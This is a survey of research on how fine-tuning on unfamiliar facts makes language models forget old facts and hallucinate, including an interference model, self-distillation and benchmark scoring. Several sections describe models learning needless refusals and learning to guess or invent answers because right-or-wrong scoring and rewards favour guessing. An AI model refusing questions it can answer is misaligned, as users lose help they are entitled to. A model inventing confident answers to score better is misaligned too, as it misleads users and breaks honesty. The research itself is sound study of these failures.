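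Training on half-known facts can also change which other facts a model knows. Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on MaybeKnown facts only and then reclassified all the facts. About 31% of the WeaklyKnown facts had moved up to MaybeKnown or HighlyKnown, as had 3% of the Unknown ones. For LLaMA3-8B the figures were 43% and 8%. The researchers suspect that the models worked out some of these facts from related ones. Better recall of stored facts seems a simpler explanation for most of these changes, and some facts change category by chance each time the test is repeated.

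Even in this case, 21% of Qwen2-7B's HighlyKnown facts and 14% of LLaMA3-8B's dropped to a lower category. The harm is smaller than these figures suggest, because one wrong greedy answer in ten is enough to demote a fact.

### What early stopping and filtering achieve

The 2024 results suggest two ways to limit the damage. A developer can stop early, after the model has learned most of the Known examples and before it has learned many Unknown ones. In the half-and-half dataset this preserved 4.2 points of accuracy. Or the developer can filter out the Unknown examples, which makes the length of training matter much less. (In a further experiment, replacing the Unknown answers with "I don't know" also kept accuracy from falling on the questions that the model chose to answer.)

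Filtering and early stopping both protect old facts by keeping the model from learning new ones. That is fine if the new facts are incidental. For example, the Tarn company might fine-tune on old support chats to teach a tone of voice, and some of the chats might mention obscure parts. Neither method helps if the company wants the model to know the Tarn 4's battery life. Filtering would delete the example containing that fact, and early stopping would probably end the training before the model learned it.

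Early stopping also requires a clear best time to stop, and Gekhman and colleagues point out that this time may differ for each task in a dataset with many tasks. Training for only a few epochs isn't necessarily safe either. Ye and colleagues trained on each example only once, and LLaMA-3-8B still scored almost 9 points lower after 1,920 never-completed facts than after 240. One reason may be that they used batches of 8 examples, while Gekhman and colleagues used 128 in their 2024 study. One pass over 1,920 examples therefore updated the weights 240 times, about as many times as five epochs did in the 2024 study. It is better for developers to monitor accuracy on facts the model already knew than to rely on a fixed number of epochs.

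Filtering requires the developer to find the Unknown examples first, which used to take many answers per question. At 170 answers per question, the 2024 study needed more than 15 million to sort its whole dataset. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) tested whether fewer would be enough, using 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia and five open models with 8–120 billion parameters. They asked each question eight times in Arabic and eight times in English. When a single answer marked a fact as unknown, the full test agreed 91–97% of the time. Of the facts unknown to one model, 76–99% were also unknown to another, so a developer can reuse part of the work when changing models.

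These figures depend on how obscure the facts were. Labeling every fact as unknown would already have been right 71–88% of the time. In a dataset like EntityQuestions, where only about a third of the facts are Unknown, a single wrong answer would be weaker evidence that the model doesn't know the fact, because it also often gets MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown facts wrong.

Meta soon trained Llama 3 with fine-tuning data matched to what the model knew. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) cites the study for the principle that post-training should align the model to "know what it knows" instead of adding knowledge. Meta asked the model questions about passages from its pretraining data and used the results to train it to answer only when it had the knowledge.

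### Longer answers and uneven mixtures

The original experiment used one model, one-line questions and exact matching. It updated all the model's weights and did not include the other kinds of tasks found in a normal instruction dataset. Its measure of hallucination was indirect, because a fall in test accuracy reflects lost facts and is only weak evidence that the model has become more likely to invent answers.

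*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) tested a lighter form of fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that are added to them. The researchers used LoRA to teach between 1 and 3,000 unknown facts to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model already trained as an assistant. The model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell as the number of new facts grew, so keeping the original weights fixed was not enough to prevent damage.

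Mixing in facts that the model already knew well reduced the number of old facts it lost, but it also reduced the number of new facts it learned. With 3,000 new facts and nothing added, the model learned 98% of them in ten epochs. With ten facts it already knew well added for each new one, it learned 48%. With ten paraphrases of each new question added instead, it learned 99%, but it lost more old facts than it did with the known facts added.

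How the unknown facts are distributed across relations also matters. The 2024 study spread its Unknown examples evenly over the relations, so every relation in a mixed dataset also had Known examples. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped this restriction in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They invented people with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major, and taught Qwen2.5-1.5B some of these facts through continued pretraining, so they knew exactly which ones it had seen. Then they fine-tuned it on questions for three epochs. When all the questions about one attribute concerned people whose details the model had never seen, its accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for people whose details it had learned. Accuracy on the other attributes and on real Wikidata questions also fell, but by less.

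The researchers then changed only some of the questions about an attribute. If the remaining known examples stayed in the data, accuracy fell slowly until the unknown ones were in the majority. If the known examples were removed, even a few unknown ones did severe damage. They found the same with EntityQuestions. A company's fine-tuning set can easily contain only unknown examples of one type of question. If its only questions about battery life concern the Tarn 4 and other new products, every example of that type is unknown, even if the type makes up just 2% of the data. The finding suggests adding some questions about devices whose battery life the model already knows.

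The best evidence on long answers comes from *Stick to What You Know*, by Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026). They took full, human-written replies to all kinds of requests from ordinary instruction data and split each reply into separate claims. A claim counted as known if Qwen3-4B-Base could recall it when asked in several different wordings, and about 79% of the factual claims were known. They then rewrote the replies so that all, half or none of the factual claims were known, keeping the prompts and the number of refusals the same in each version. In one test, they asked the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people.

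| Known share of factual claims in training | Share of the model's claims that were correct | Number of correct claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 |

Raising the share of unknown claims in the fine-tuning examples from none to half made a large difference to long answers, but raising it from half to all made almost none. On a second test, which covered a wider range of subjects, 84.7% of the model's claims were correct after fine-tuning with no unknown claims, 78.7% with half unknown and 79.0% with all unknown.

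The improvement comes partly from the model saying less. The model trained only on known claims refused to write 214 of the 500 biographies and gave far fewer correct facts in total. In a closely related run, Becker and colleagues found that almost all refusals were for subjects about which a normally fine-tuned model made false statements. Leaving out the hardest subjects raises the share of correct claims even if the model recalls facts no better than before. This may still be useful for a support assistant, since giving a wrong battery life can do more harm than giving none. The benefit in the 2024 experiment was different, because the models trained without Unknown facts answered every question and got more of them right.

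## Why learning new facts can damage old ones

Kaplan and colleagues simplified the 2024 experiment to find out why fine-tuning on new facts makes a model lose old ones. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 8,000 facts it could reliably recall and 8,000 it could not recall. They then tested it on other facts it had reliably recalled before fine-tuning, covering the same four relations, such as which country a place is in.

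As in 2024, the damage came late. Accuracy on the test facts peaked at 93% in the first epoch or two, then fell to 78% and levelled off once the model had learned the unknown facts. A copy trained only on known facts stayed at about 96%.

### Three possible causes

One possible cause is the habit Schulman described, where the model answers even when it doesn't know the relevant facts. If so, training on any set of unknown facts should do about the same damage, no matter what the names in it look like.

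Another possible explanation is limited capacity. A network can store only so much, and new facts may displace old ones as it fills up. If so, the damage should grow with the number of new facts and spread fairly evenly over the old ones.

The last is interference. A network represents similar names by similar vectors, so a weight change that teaches it something about one name also affects its answers about similar names. New facts should therefore do the most damage when their subjects resemble those of old facts, and almost none when their subjects resemble nothing else.

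### Bergadena and Loc_fcfb46ee

To separate these causes, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some names combined pieces of real place names, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. The others were random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. Everything else, including the wording of the questions, was the same. They taught the model between 1,000 and a million of these facts and measured how far its accuracy on real places fell from its peak.

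The model learned all the new facts in every case. Its score on real places fell by 39 points when it learned about a million places with name-like labels, but by only 0 to 4 points when the labels were random identifiers, regardless of how many there were.

This is strong evidence against limited capacity as the explanation, because both sets contained the same number of facts. A rough calculation supports this conclusion. At two bits per parameter, a model of this size can store about three billion bits, and a million answers chosen from about 200 countries need only about eight million. The habit of answering does not explain the difference either, since both sets gave the model equal practice in answering questions about unknown places.

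The answers made little difference. The researchers repeated the million-fact test, replacing the real countries with invented country names or random labels. The model lost 38–41 points with name-like places, whatever the answers were, compared with about 4 points with random identifiers.

In another test with 10,000 facts, they varied how closely the names resembled real ones by replacing one or two tokens of each name-like place with pieces of random identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the resemblance inside the model using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

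| New place names | Average similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The losses rank in the same order as the similarities. A developer could therefore get some idea of the risk before training by comparing the model's internal representations of the new and old names.

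Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning, so their experiments measure only lost facts. Fine-tuning may well also teach a model to make up answers, but that does not explain why this model began giving wrong locations for real places.

### How a new fact changes an old answer

Kaplan and colleagues explain the effect of resemblance with a simple model of memory. It treats everything the network knows about places as one table of associations. Each place x has a key k(x), the vector by which the network represents its name, and each answer y has a vector u(y). The memory is a matrix with one term for each stored fact:

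W = Σₓ u(f(x)) k(x)ᵀ,

where f(x) is the stored answer for x. Asked about x, the network gives each possible answer y the score

s(x, y) = u(y)ᵀ W k(x)

and picks the answer with the highest score. In effect, every stored fact votes for its own answer, and its vote counts for more the better its key matches k(x).

A training step on a new fact, with subject n and answer a, changes the memory by

ΔW = η (u(a) − ū) k(n)ᵀ.

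Here η is the learning rate, and ū is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the probability that the model currently gives each answer. The new fact goes into the same matrix as the old ones, so it also changes the scores for an old subject h. For each answer y, the change is

η × u(y)ᵀ(u(a) − ū) × k(n)ᵀk(h).

The last factor is the key overlap, which measures how similar the two subjects' keys are.

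Suppose the new fact is that Bergadena is in Greece. The training step raises the score of Greece for Bergadena, but it also raises it for Milan. If all keys have length 1, an overlap of 0.7 means that Milan gets 70% of the increase. The model loses the old fact once Greece scores higher than Italy for Milan. Learning that Loc_fcfb46ee is in Greece raises the score of Greece for that name by just as much, but less of the increase reaches Milan. The problem is more severe for the Tarn company. Teaching a model that the Tarn 4 runs for nine hours also raises the score of nine hours for the Tarn 3, because the two names are almost identical.

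When there are many new facts, the pushes towards different countries partly cancel. What remains acts like random noise on the scores, and its size depends on

S = Σₙ (k(n)ᵀk(h))²,

which is the number of new facts times their average squared overlap with the old one. The chance of losing the old fact is then roughly

g(m / (η √(S/d))),

where m is the right answer's lead over the runner-up before fine-tuning, d is the number of dimensions of the vectors, and g is a decreasing function. S becomes large when there are many new facts and they also resemble the old one, which fits the steep losses from name-like places. The formula also implies that a fact with a small lead is easier to lose. In the main experiment, accuracy fell by about 21 points on facts the model had known with only some prompts, compared with about 13 on those it had known with every prompt.

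The formula predicts the order of the losses better than their size. Even random identifiers had a similarity of 0.45 to real cities, so their overlap was far from zero. The derivation also assumes that the keys stay fixed during training, but they move. In a middle layer, the vectors for real places drifted by about 11% (measured as cosine distance) while the model learned name-like places, and by about 5% while it learned random identifiers. Interference therefore probably changes both the stored associations and the vectors used to look them up.

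### Collapse before learning

In these experiments, old facts faded as the model learned new ones, but Zucchet and colleagues found that the damage can come earlier. Once their small network had learned the biographies of 64,000 invented people, they fine-tuned it on biographies of new people. Its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, when it had learned almost nothing about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people.

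At the start of fine-tuning, the network gave confident wrong answers about the new people because it had never learned to use general statistics, such as how common each university is, for unfamiliar names. The first updates therefore had to correct large errors, and they damaged old associations before the network learned anything specific about the new people.

This damage might occur in attention, which could stop picking out the person's name, or in the feed-forward layers, where the learned associations could change. The evidence suggests the feed-forward layers. Attention patterns barely changed, and a toy network with no attention, just one hidden layer trained on 8,192 pairs of vectors, showed the same collapse.

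The collapse also happened only when the fine-tuning data covered people who were absent from pretraining. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of the model on people who had appeared only rarely in pretraining, its accuracy on them rose from about 50% to nearly 70%, with no sudden drop in accuracy on older facts. Strengthening facts from pretraining seems much safer than adding facts about new subjects.

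### Learning new facts without losing old ones

If interference causes the damage, a remedy should limit how far new facts change the answers to other questions. Self-distillation does this by keeping the model's predictions close to those of an earlier copy of itself. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learned the question format, and froze a copy as the "teacher". They then trained on the full mixture with the loss

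L = −log p(a) + λ τ² KL(q_τ, p_τ),

averaged over the tokens of the answer. Here p is the model's probability distribution over next tokens, q is the teacher's, and a is the correct token. The term KL(q, p) = Σᵥ q(v) log(q(v)/p(v)) is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they move apart. The weight λ was 1. The subscript τ means that the scores behind both distributions are divided by a temperature, here 0.5.

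The two parts of the loss seem to conflict on a new fact, because the teacher does not know the answer. But they can both have some of what they ask for. With λ = 1 and τ = 1, the distribution that makes the loss smallest is

p(v) = ½ q(v) + ½ if v is the correct token, and ½ q(v) otherwise.

The correct token gets at least half the probability, which is enough for the model to choose it. The rest of the distribution keeps the teacher's relative preferences among the other candidates. (The formula is only a guide to the main runs, which used the lower temperature.)

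The table gives results after fine-tuning on the 16,000 real facts. For the methods with adjustable settings, it shows the setting that worked best.

| Training method | Old facts still correct | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Penalty on distance from earlier weights | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 82.6% | 94.8% |
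| LoRA | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |
| Attention layers only | 93.1% | 1.0% |
| Known facts only | 95.8% | none in the data |

With self-distillation, the drop from the peak was 2 points instead of about 15, and the model still learned almost all the new facts. Results were similar for larger Qwen and Llama models.

The other methods that allow learning all limit changes to the weights. Weight decay shrinks the weights, and elastic weight consolidation penalises changes most heavily in the weights that seem to matter most for old knowledge. Elastic weight consolidation was at a disadvantage here because it needs the original training data, and the researchers had to use a sample of known facts instead. A stronger version preserved 86.9% of the old facts, but the model then learned only 44.4% of the new ones.

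The memory model suggests why these methods do less well. The size of the update ΔW depends on the new fact's key and answer, not on the old fact's key. Penalizing the size therefore restricts harmless and harmful changes alike, whereas self-distillation acts directly on the answer scores, where interference causes harm. In the test with 10,000 invented places, self-distillation worked about as well when the researchers applied it only to the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position, but it did not help when they used 76 random tokens. Apparently, the ranking of plausible answers needs protecting.

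Training only the attention layers also protects old facts, but it does so by almost completely blocking new ones. The model still learned the question format. Training only the feed-forward layers gave nearly the same result as standard fine-tuning, which fits the evidence that most facts are stored there. The paper is inconsistent about attention-only training. According to an appendix, training the whole attention block is not enough to prevent forgetting, and a developer must train just one of its weight matrices, but the paper's figures for the small model show hardly any difference between the two. A developer should therefore check that attention-only training works before relying on it.

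Leaving out the unknown facts also made the model worse at questions it had previously answered correctly only in occasional random samples. Accuracy on these questions fell from roughly 15% to below 5% in the copy trained only on known facts, while standard fine-tuning left it at about 14%.

#### A test on ordinary instructions

Facts are less concentrated in a real instruction dataset such as Alpaca, where they appear only in passing among general instructions and responses. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same small model on 15,000 Alpaca examples, then asked it 229 questions about facts it had reliably known. Accuracy was 79.5% with standard fine-tuning, 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training.

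They also had a larger model compare the base model's and each trained version's replies to 200 instructions with reference answers. It chose the standard version's replies 50.5% of the time, the self-distilled version's 52.3%, the attention-only version's 47.2% and the base model's about 39%. Repeated tests of the base model varied by a point or two, so self-distillation at least did not make the replies worse.

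Old facts benefited as expected, but only slightly. The standard version started at 82.1%, so its net loss was about six questions. It reached 86.9% after three epochs, higher than either remedy achieved at any point, and stopping there would have avoided the loss.

#### Replay and varied examples

Zucchet and colleagues tried replay, the more traditional remedy, by mixing biographies of the original people into fine-tuning. The initial collapse still happened, but the network then recovered some of the damaged facts and ended up losing less.

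Chen, Geng and colleagues found similar limits in larger models in *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models* (2024). They trained models such as Llama-3-8B on 2,000 unfamiliar facts until each model answered all of them correctly, then trained it on something else. When the first facts came from the trivia dataset TriviaQA and the later training used another set of facts, accuracy on the TriviaQA facts fell to 39.8% on average. Replaying 10% of the TriviaQA facts during the later training did not raise it above 60%.

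One reason may be that replay mainly protects the facts it repeats. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model to match biological terms with their database identifiers. The model had already learned 43 of these pairs, and those included in the training data were 90% less likely to be lost than those left out. The sample is small, but if the pattern holds, replay is seriously limited, because nobody can replay everything a model has learned.

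Mixing in unrelated text can also help. Chen and colleagues added random word sequences to the first round of training and general text to the second. In their hardest case, where the first set was random strings paired with other random strings, this raised final accuracy from 13.5% to 53.2%, compared with 41.6% from replaying 10% of the pairs. Their analysis suggests that the mixture made the model store the facts across more layers.

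In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, random identifiers were the new facts, and learning them did little damage to old ones. Here, random strings were the old facts, which the model had only just learned, and they were the easiest to forget. After training on more strings of the same kind, the model remembered just 0.5% of the first set. Interference between similar keys would explain this, since random strings resemble one another, but it does not so easily explain why training on a set of ordinary facts reduced accuracy on the strings to 2.1%.

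The form of the new training data also matters. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another. When they taught each fact by repeating a statement of it in two formats, the model could answer 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts after learning the twentieth. When they used 24 varied examples per fact, including questions and applications, it could answer 46%.

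They then tested varied examples separately for an early fact and for the ten facts taught after it. Varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy on the early fact by about 38 points, while varied examples for the early fact itself had no clear effect. So the company can help the model remember the Tarn 3's battery life by teaching it the Tarn 4's in varied forms. However, part of this benefit may come from smaller weight changes, since repeating one sentence changed the weights more than the same number of steps on varied examples.

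### Erased or only out of reach

Developers can't tell from a wrong answer whether the old fact is gone from the weights or still there but harder to retrieve. If it is still there, they may be able to recover it without teaching it again.

The recall tests by Calderon and colleagues showed that reasoning can bring back many stored facts that a model cannot produce directly, but only 5–20% of facts that did not seem to be stored. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why reasoning helps with questions that need no reasoning. Part of the benefit came from extra computation. When they replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on one set of factual questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. Recalling related facts brought a further gain. Both studies tested finished models, so they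 show that stored facts can be hard to retrieve, but not that fine-tuning makes them so.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, use "spurious forgetting" for cases where fine-tuning lowers a model's performance but leaves the underlying knowledge in place. They argue that early training steps on a new task often disrupt the link between an old task and the knowledge it needs. Freezing the model's bottom layers reduced the problem.

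O'Neill and colleagues found signs of such hidden knowledge. In 54 cases, the model trained on repeated statements could no longer answer any question about an earlier fact. But the log probability it gave to a sentence stating that fact kept a median of 69% of its increase from training. Most of the model's wrong answers contained something from a later fact, possibly because that fact interfered with recall. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers did not show that the right answers could be recovered from the model.

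Chen and colleagues also suspected that the old facts were hidden rather than lost. In one comparison, replaying 10% of the old facts alongside training on other kinds of data raised final accuracy from 40.1% to 83.9%, far more than the repeated facts alone could explain. But the replay happened during the second round of training, so it may have prevented the loss instead of reversing it.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) provide much better evidence, because old facts came back without any replay. They trained a small transformer on two groups of invented people, A and B. For each attribute, they split the possible answers in two, so that, for example, people in A came from one set of cities and people in B from another. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from B's half. Accuracy on group A collapsed, partly recovered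 as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined. When the new people's answers came from both halves, accuracy on group A only declined slowly.

The explanation starts from something all the keys have in common. Questions about home towns use similar wording whoever they are about, so the key of fact i has a shared part μ and an individual part eᵢ:

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ,

where α sets how much the keys share. At first, every new example pushes the model towards the same half of the answers. Through the shared part, this push moves the vectors of all the old facts in the same direction, and answers in A's half lose out. The differences between the old facts survive, though. In a simplified version of the network, most facts in A still had the right answer ranked first within A's half, even at the lowest point.

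Recovery depends on normalisation, a standard step that rescales each vector to a fixed length. Because the length is fixed, a large shared shift shrinks the part of the vector that is specific to each fact. This also hurts the new facts once the model has learned their individual answers, so further training reduces the shift and the old answers reappear. Meanwhile, changes specific to each old fact keep building up and cause the slow decline.

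To test this, Palit and colleagues took the fine-tuned transformer's answer scores for group A and subtracted the average change since the start of fine-tuning. This removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. The sudden loss was therefore a loss of access, and it resembles the early collapse that Zucchet and colleagues saw. Kaplan and colleagues' experiment probably shows more of the slow kind of damage. Its new places were in the same countries as its old ones, so training created no shared push towards a separate set of answers. The vectors of old places shifted relative to one another instead of moving together.

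The collapse also appeared in OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained model. The model partly recovered the old facts when the new ones were random details about invented people. But when the new facts were the manufacturers of real products, its recall of the old facts kept declining even after it had learned every new one. The researchers think this happens because a product's type helps predict its manufacturer, so the shared shift remains useful and training never reverses it.

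Even then, most of the lost facts were still in the weights. Palit and colleagues removed the single largest direction of change from each weight matrix, and the model recalled most of them again. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit made the model lose some of the new facts, but at equal accuracy on new facts, the edited model still recalled more old ones. The comparison covers only one pretrained model, and the products differed from the invented people in other ways. But facts about the Tarn 4 are more like the product facts, so the company should not count on further training to restore the model's recall of the Tarn 3's battery life.

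## How fine-tuning can teach a model to guess

A model can give a false answer because it has forgotten a fact, but it may also make up a fact it never learned, such as the Tarn 4's weight. Protecting old facts cannot prevent such guesses, and Schulman argued in 2023 that ordinary fine-tuning makes them more likely.

### A confident answer with nothing behind it

Schulman's example, as The Decoder reports it, is a fine-tuning question about the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. The person who wrote the training answer, "Solo", knew it. Suppose the model does not, because the film never came up in its pretraining data. SFT still tries to make this loss small:

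L = −log P("Solo" | question).

The loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the written answer, "Solo", not on whether the model has any basis for that answer. A model that replies "I don't know" gets a large loss, just as it would for naming the wrong film.

Goldberg, who makes the same argument at greater length, describes two ways the model can reduce the loss. It can memorise this one answer, which does little harm but also little good, because the developer wants it to handle questions outside the training set. Or it can learn something more general, such as producing a plausible film title whenever someone asks for one. If fine-tuning generalises in this case, as it is supposed to, the model learns to make things up.

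The opposite mismatch teaches a model to refuse needlessly. If the training response is "I don't know" and the model could have answered, the same loss pushes it to withhold a fact it has learned. This can easily happen when developers train a small model on a larger one's answers, as many did with ChatGPT's in 2023. Schulman predicted that the small model would hallucinate more, because it would be imitating answers it had no basis for. Goldberg adds that it may learn to decline questions that it could have answered but the larger model could not. Because the two models have learned different facts, one dataset can teach both hallucination and needless refusal.

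Schulman thought that SFT could teach a model to express doubt, but that it would take RL to teach it when to do so. Goldberg goes further and argues that training on knowledge-seeking questions requires RL, because nobody knows which facts the model has learned. That premise is too strong, since a developer can find out a good deal by questioning the model before fine-tuning it.

### What models say about unfamiliar questions

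In 2024, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, did this with Llama 2 7B, a small open model from the previous year. They suspected that a model has trouble learning the individual answers to unfamiliar questions, so it learns one blind guess that does reasonably well on all of them. If q(y) is the share of unfamiliar training examples with the response y, the best blind guess is the distribution P that minimises

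−Σᵧ q(y) log P(y),

and the minimum is at P = q. The model should therefore respond to unfamiliar questions with the same mix of responses that it saw for unfamiliar questions in training. If "I don't know" never appeared among those, it should never be the default.

One test used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The researchers counted a question as unfamiliar if the pretrained model gave the right letter a low probability. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on questions whose answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. For a second copy, the answers to familiar questions were still spread evenly, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both copies favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first copy's predictions approached an even spread, while the second copy's moved towards B and C.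 The second copy very likely learned this preference from the unfamiliar training examples, because only those had uneven answers.

The other test used short trivia questions from TriviaQA. The researchers measured how unfamiliar each question was by sampling 12 answers from the pretrained model and counting the wrong ones. A copy trained on the correct answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. A copy trained to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions gave that response more often instead, and still answered most familiar questions correctly. A third copy was trained with just as many "I don't know" labels, but they were assigned without regard to familiarity. This copy learned to refuse, but its behaviour did not change with familiarity. The choice of which questions get refusals therefore matters, and a developer who adds a few hundred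 refusals to a dataset without checking what the model knows may only teach it to refuse needlessly.

The same thing happened with RL. A correct answer earned +2 and a wrong one −3. On a four-option question about which the model knows nothing, a random guess therefore earns on average

0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75.

When abstaining (declining to answer) also lost the model 3 points, guessing was the better choice, and the model guessed more as questions became less familiar. With no penalty for abstaining, it abstained more on unfamiliar questions instead. Whether RL reduces guessing therefore depends on the scores.

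#### Longer answers

Relabelling is harder for a biography or a plot summary, because someone has to write a response that leaves out only the details the model doesn't know. Kang and colleagues instead used RL, with a score of +2 for every true statement and −3 for every false one. During training, the scores came from a reward model, a second language model trained to predict them.

The reward model guesses about unfamiliar material in the same way. If all its unfamiliar training examples were true, it rated unfamiliar statements as true, which rewards the made-up claims that the developer wants to remove. To avoid this, the researchers trained the reward model on answers sampled from the same pretrained model it was built on. Both models were then unfamiliar with the same subjects, so the sampled answers about those subjects were mostly false, and the reward model learned to give unfamiliar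 material low scores.

| Training method | True statements in biographies | True statements in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 47% | 45% |
| RL, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| RL, reward model trained on the pretrained model's own answers | 64% | 80% |

The model in the last row made at least as many true statements as the SFT model, so it did not improve just by saying less. But it became vaguer about obscure subjects. Asked about the old television programme *Sam and Friends*, the SFT model described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy called Jimmy. After RL, the model called it a series of short films with puppets, which is still partly wrong.

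### Matching the examples to the model

The TriviaQA experiment also provides a way to train a model to decline to answer. The developer asks the model each training question several times and compares its answers with a reference answer. If the model does well enough, the developer keeps the reference answer in the training data. Otherwise, the developer replaces it with "I don't know".

Meta used a version of this for Llama 3 that needs no ready-made question set. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes six steps:

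1. Take a passage from the pretraining data.
2. Have Llama 3 write a factual question about it.
3. Sample several answers from Llama 3 without the passage.
4. Have Llama 3 judge whether each answer is correct, using the passage as the reference.
5. Have it also judge whether each answer is informative.
6. Where the answers are consistently informative and wrong, have it write a refusal to use as the training response.

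The informativeness check limits the procedure to invented answers, since vague or evasive answers are a different problem. Meta also collected a small set of human-labelled data on sensitive topics where the pretraining text contains contradictions or errors, because a false passage is a poor reference. The report gives no separate results for this step, so it shows what a large laboratory did but not how well it worked.

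In the 2024 experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, the most useful training examples were facts that the model got right only some of the time. If a developer relabelled every question the model got wrong even once, rather than only those it consistently got wrong, these examples would teach it to refuse.

The labels also go out of date. The Tarn company might correctly train its model to say that it doesn't know the Tarn 4's weight, then publish the weight a month later and teach it to the model. The old refusal example is then false, and reusing it would train the model to say it doesn't know the weight when it does. The company has to repeat the probing whenever it changes the model or its knowledge, and it can't reuse refusals written for another model without checking them.

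### Why guessing earns a better score

A model fine-tuned on well-matched examples still has to be evaluated, and most evaluations favour guessing. Of the ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai, Nachum and colleagues examined in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), nine score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but under its grading guide "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains invented details.

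Suppose the model thinks it has a 10% chance of naming the right weight. A correct answer scores 1, and abstaining and a wrong answer both score 0. Guessing earns 0.1 on average and abstaining earns nothing, so guessing wins, as it does at any confidence above zero. If a wrong answer costs 1 point, the guess earns

0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.8,

and the model does better to abstain.

In general, let p be the probability that the answer is right and L the penalty for a wrong one. The expected score for answering is

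p − L(1 − p).

This exceeds the 0 points for abstaining exactly when

p > L / (1 + L).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold t. A developer who wants the model to answer only when its confidence is above t should set the penalty at L = t/(1 − t). If a guess has a 10% chance of being right, a penalty of one ninth of a point cancels the advantage of guessing.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence threshold | Average score at 10% confidence | Average score at 80% confidence |
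|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −8.0 | −1.0 |

Developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by benchmark scores, so a change that replaces guesses with honest refusals can make a model look worse. This influence is indirect because, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* acknowledges, benchmarks do not change a model's weights by themselves. The effect is more direct in RL with right-or-wrong rewards, where the score is used to update the weights.

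*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the 2026 *Nature* version of this work, measured how large the apparent step backwards can be. Four leading models of late 2025 answered 4,326 short factual questions, with and without a simple check in which the model answered twice, judged whether the two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The paper gives each model's score with no penalty and with a penalty of 1. The shares of wrong answers and abstentions below are calculated from the difference between those scores and may be off by a point or two because of rounding.

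| Model | Correct / wrong / abstained | The same with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% / 1% | 61% / 9% / 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% / 7% | 42% / 14% / 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% / 4% | 36% / 15% / 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% / 33% | 34% / 20% / 46% |

The check removed roughly two to four wrong answers for every correct one it removed. Most people would want that from a support assistant, but all four models would score lower on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers. Before the check, Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of the questions and Gemini 3 Pro on almost none. This suggests that their developers handled abstention differently in training, although the comparison cannot show which training choices were responsible.

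Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can adjust to it. The four models adjusted, but not nearly enough. When the instructions set a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score under that penalty rose from 0.05 to 0.18. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining every time. One practical objection, raised in the *Nature* paper itself, is that real users rarely say how sure they want the model to be.

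### RL with a reward for abstaining

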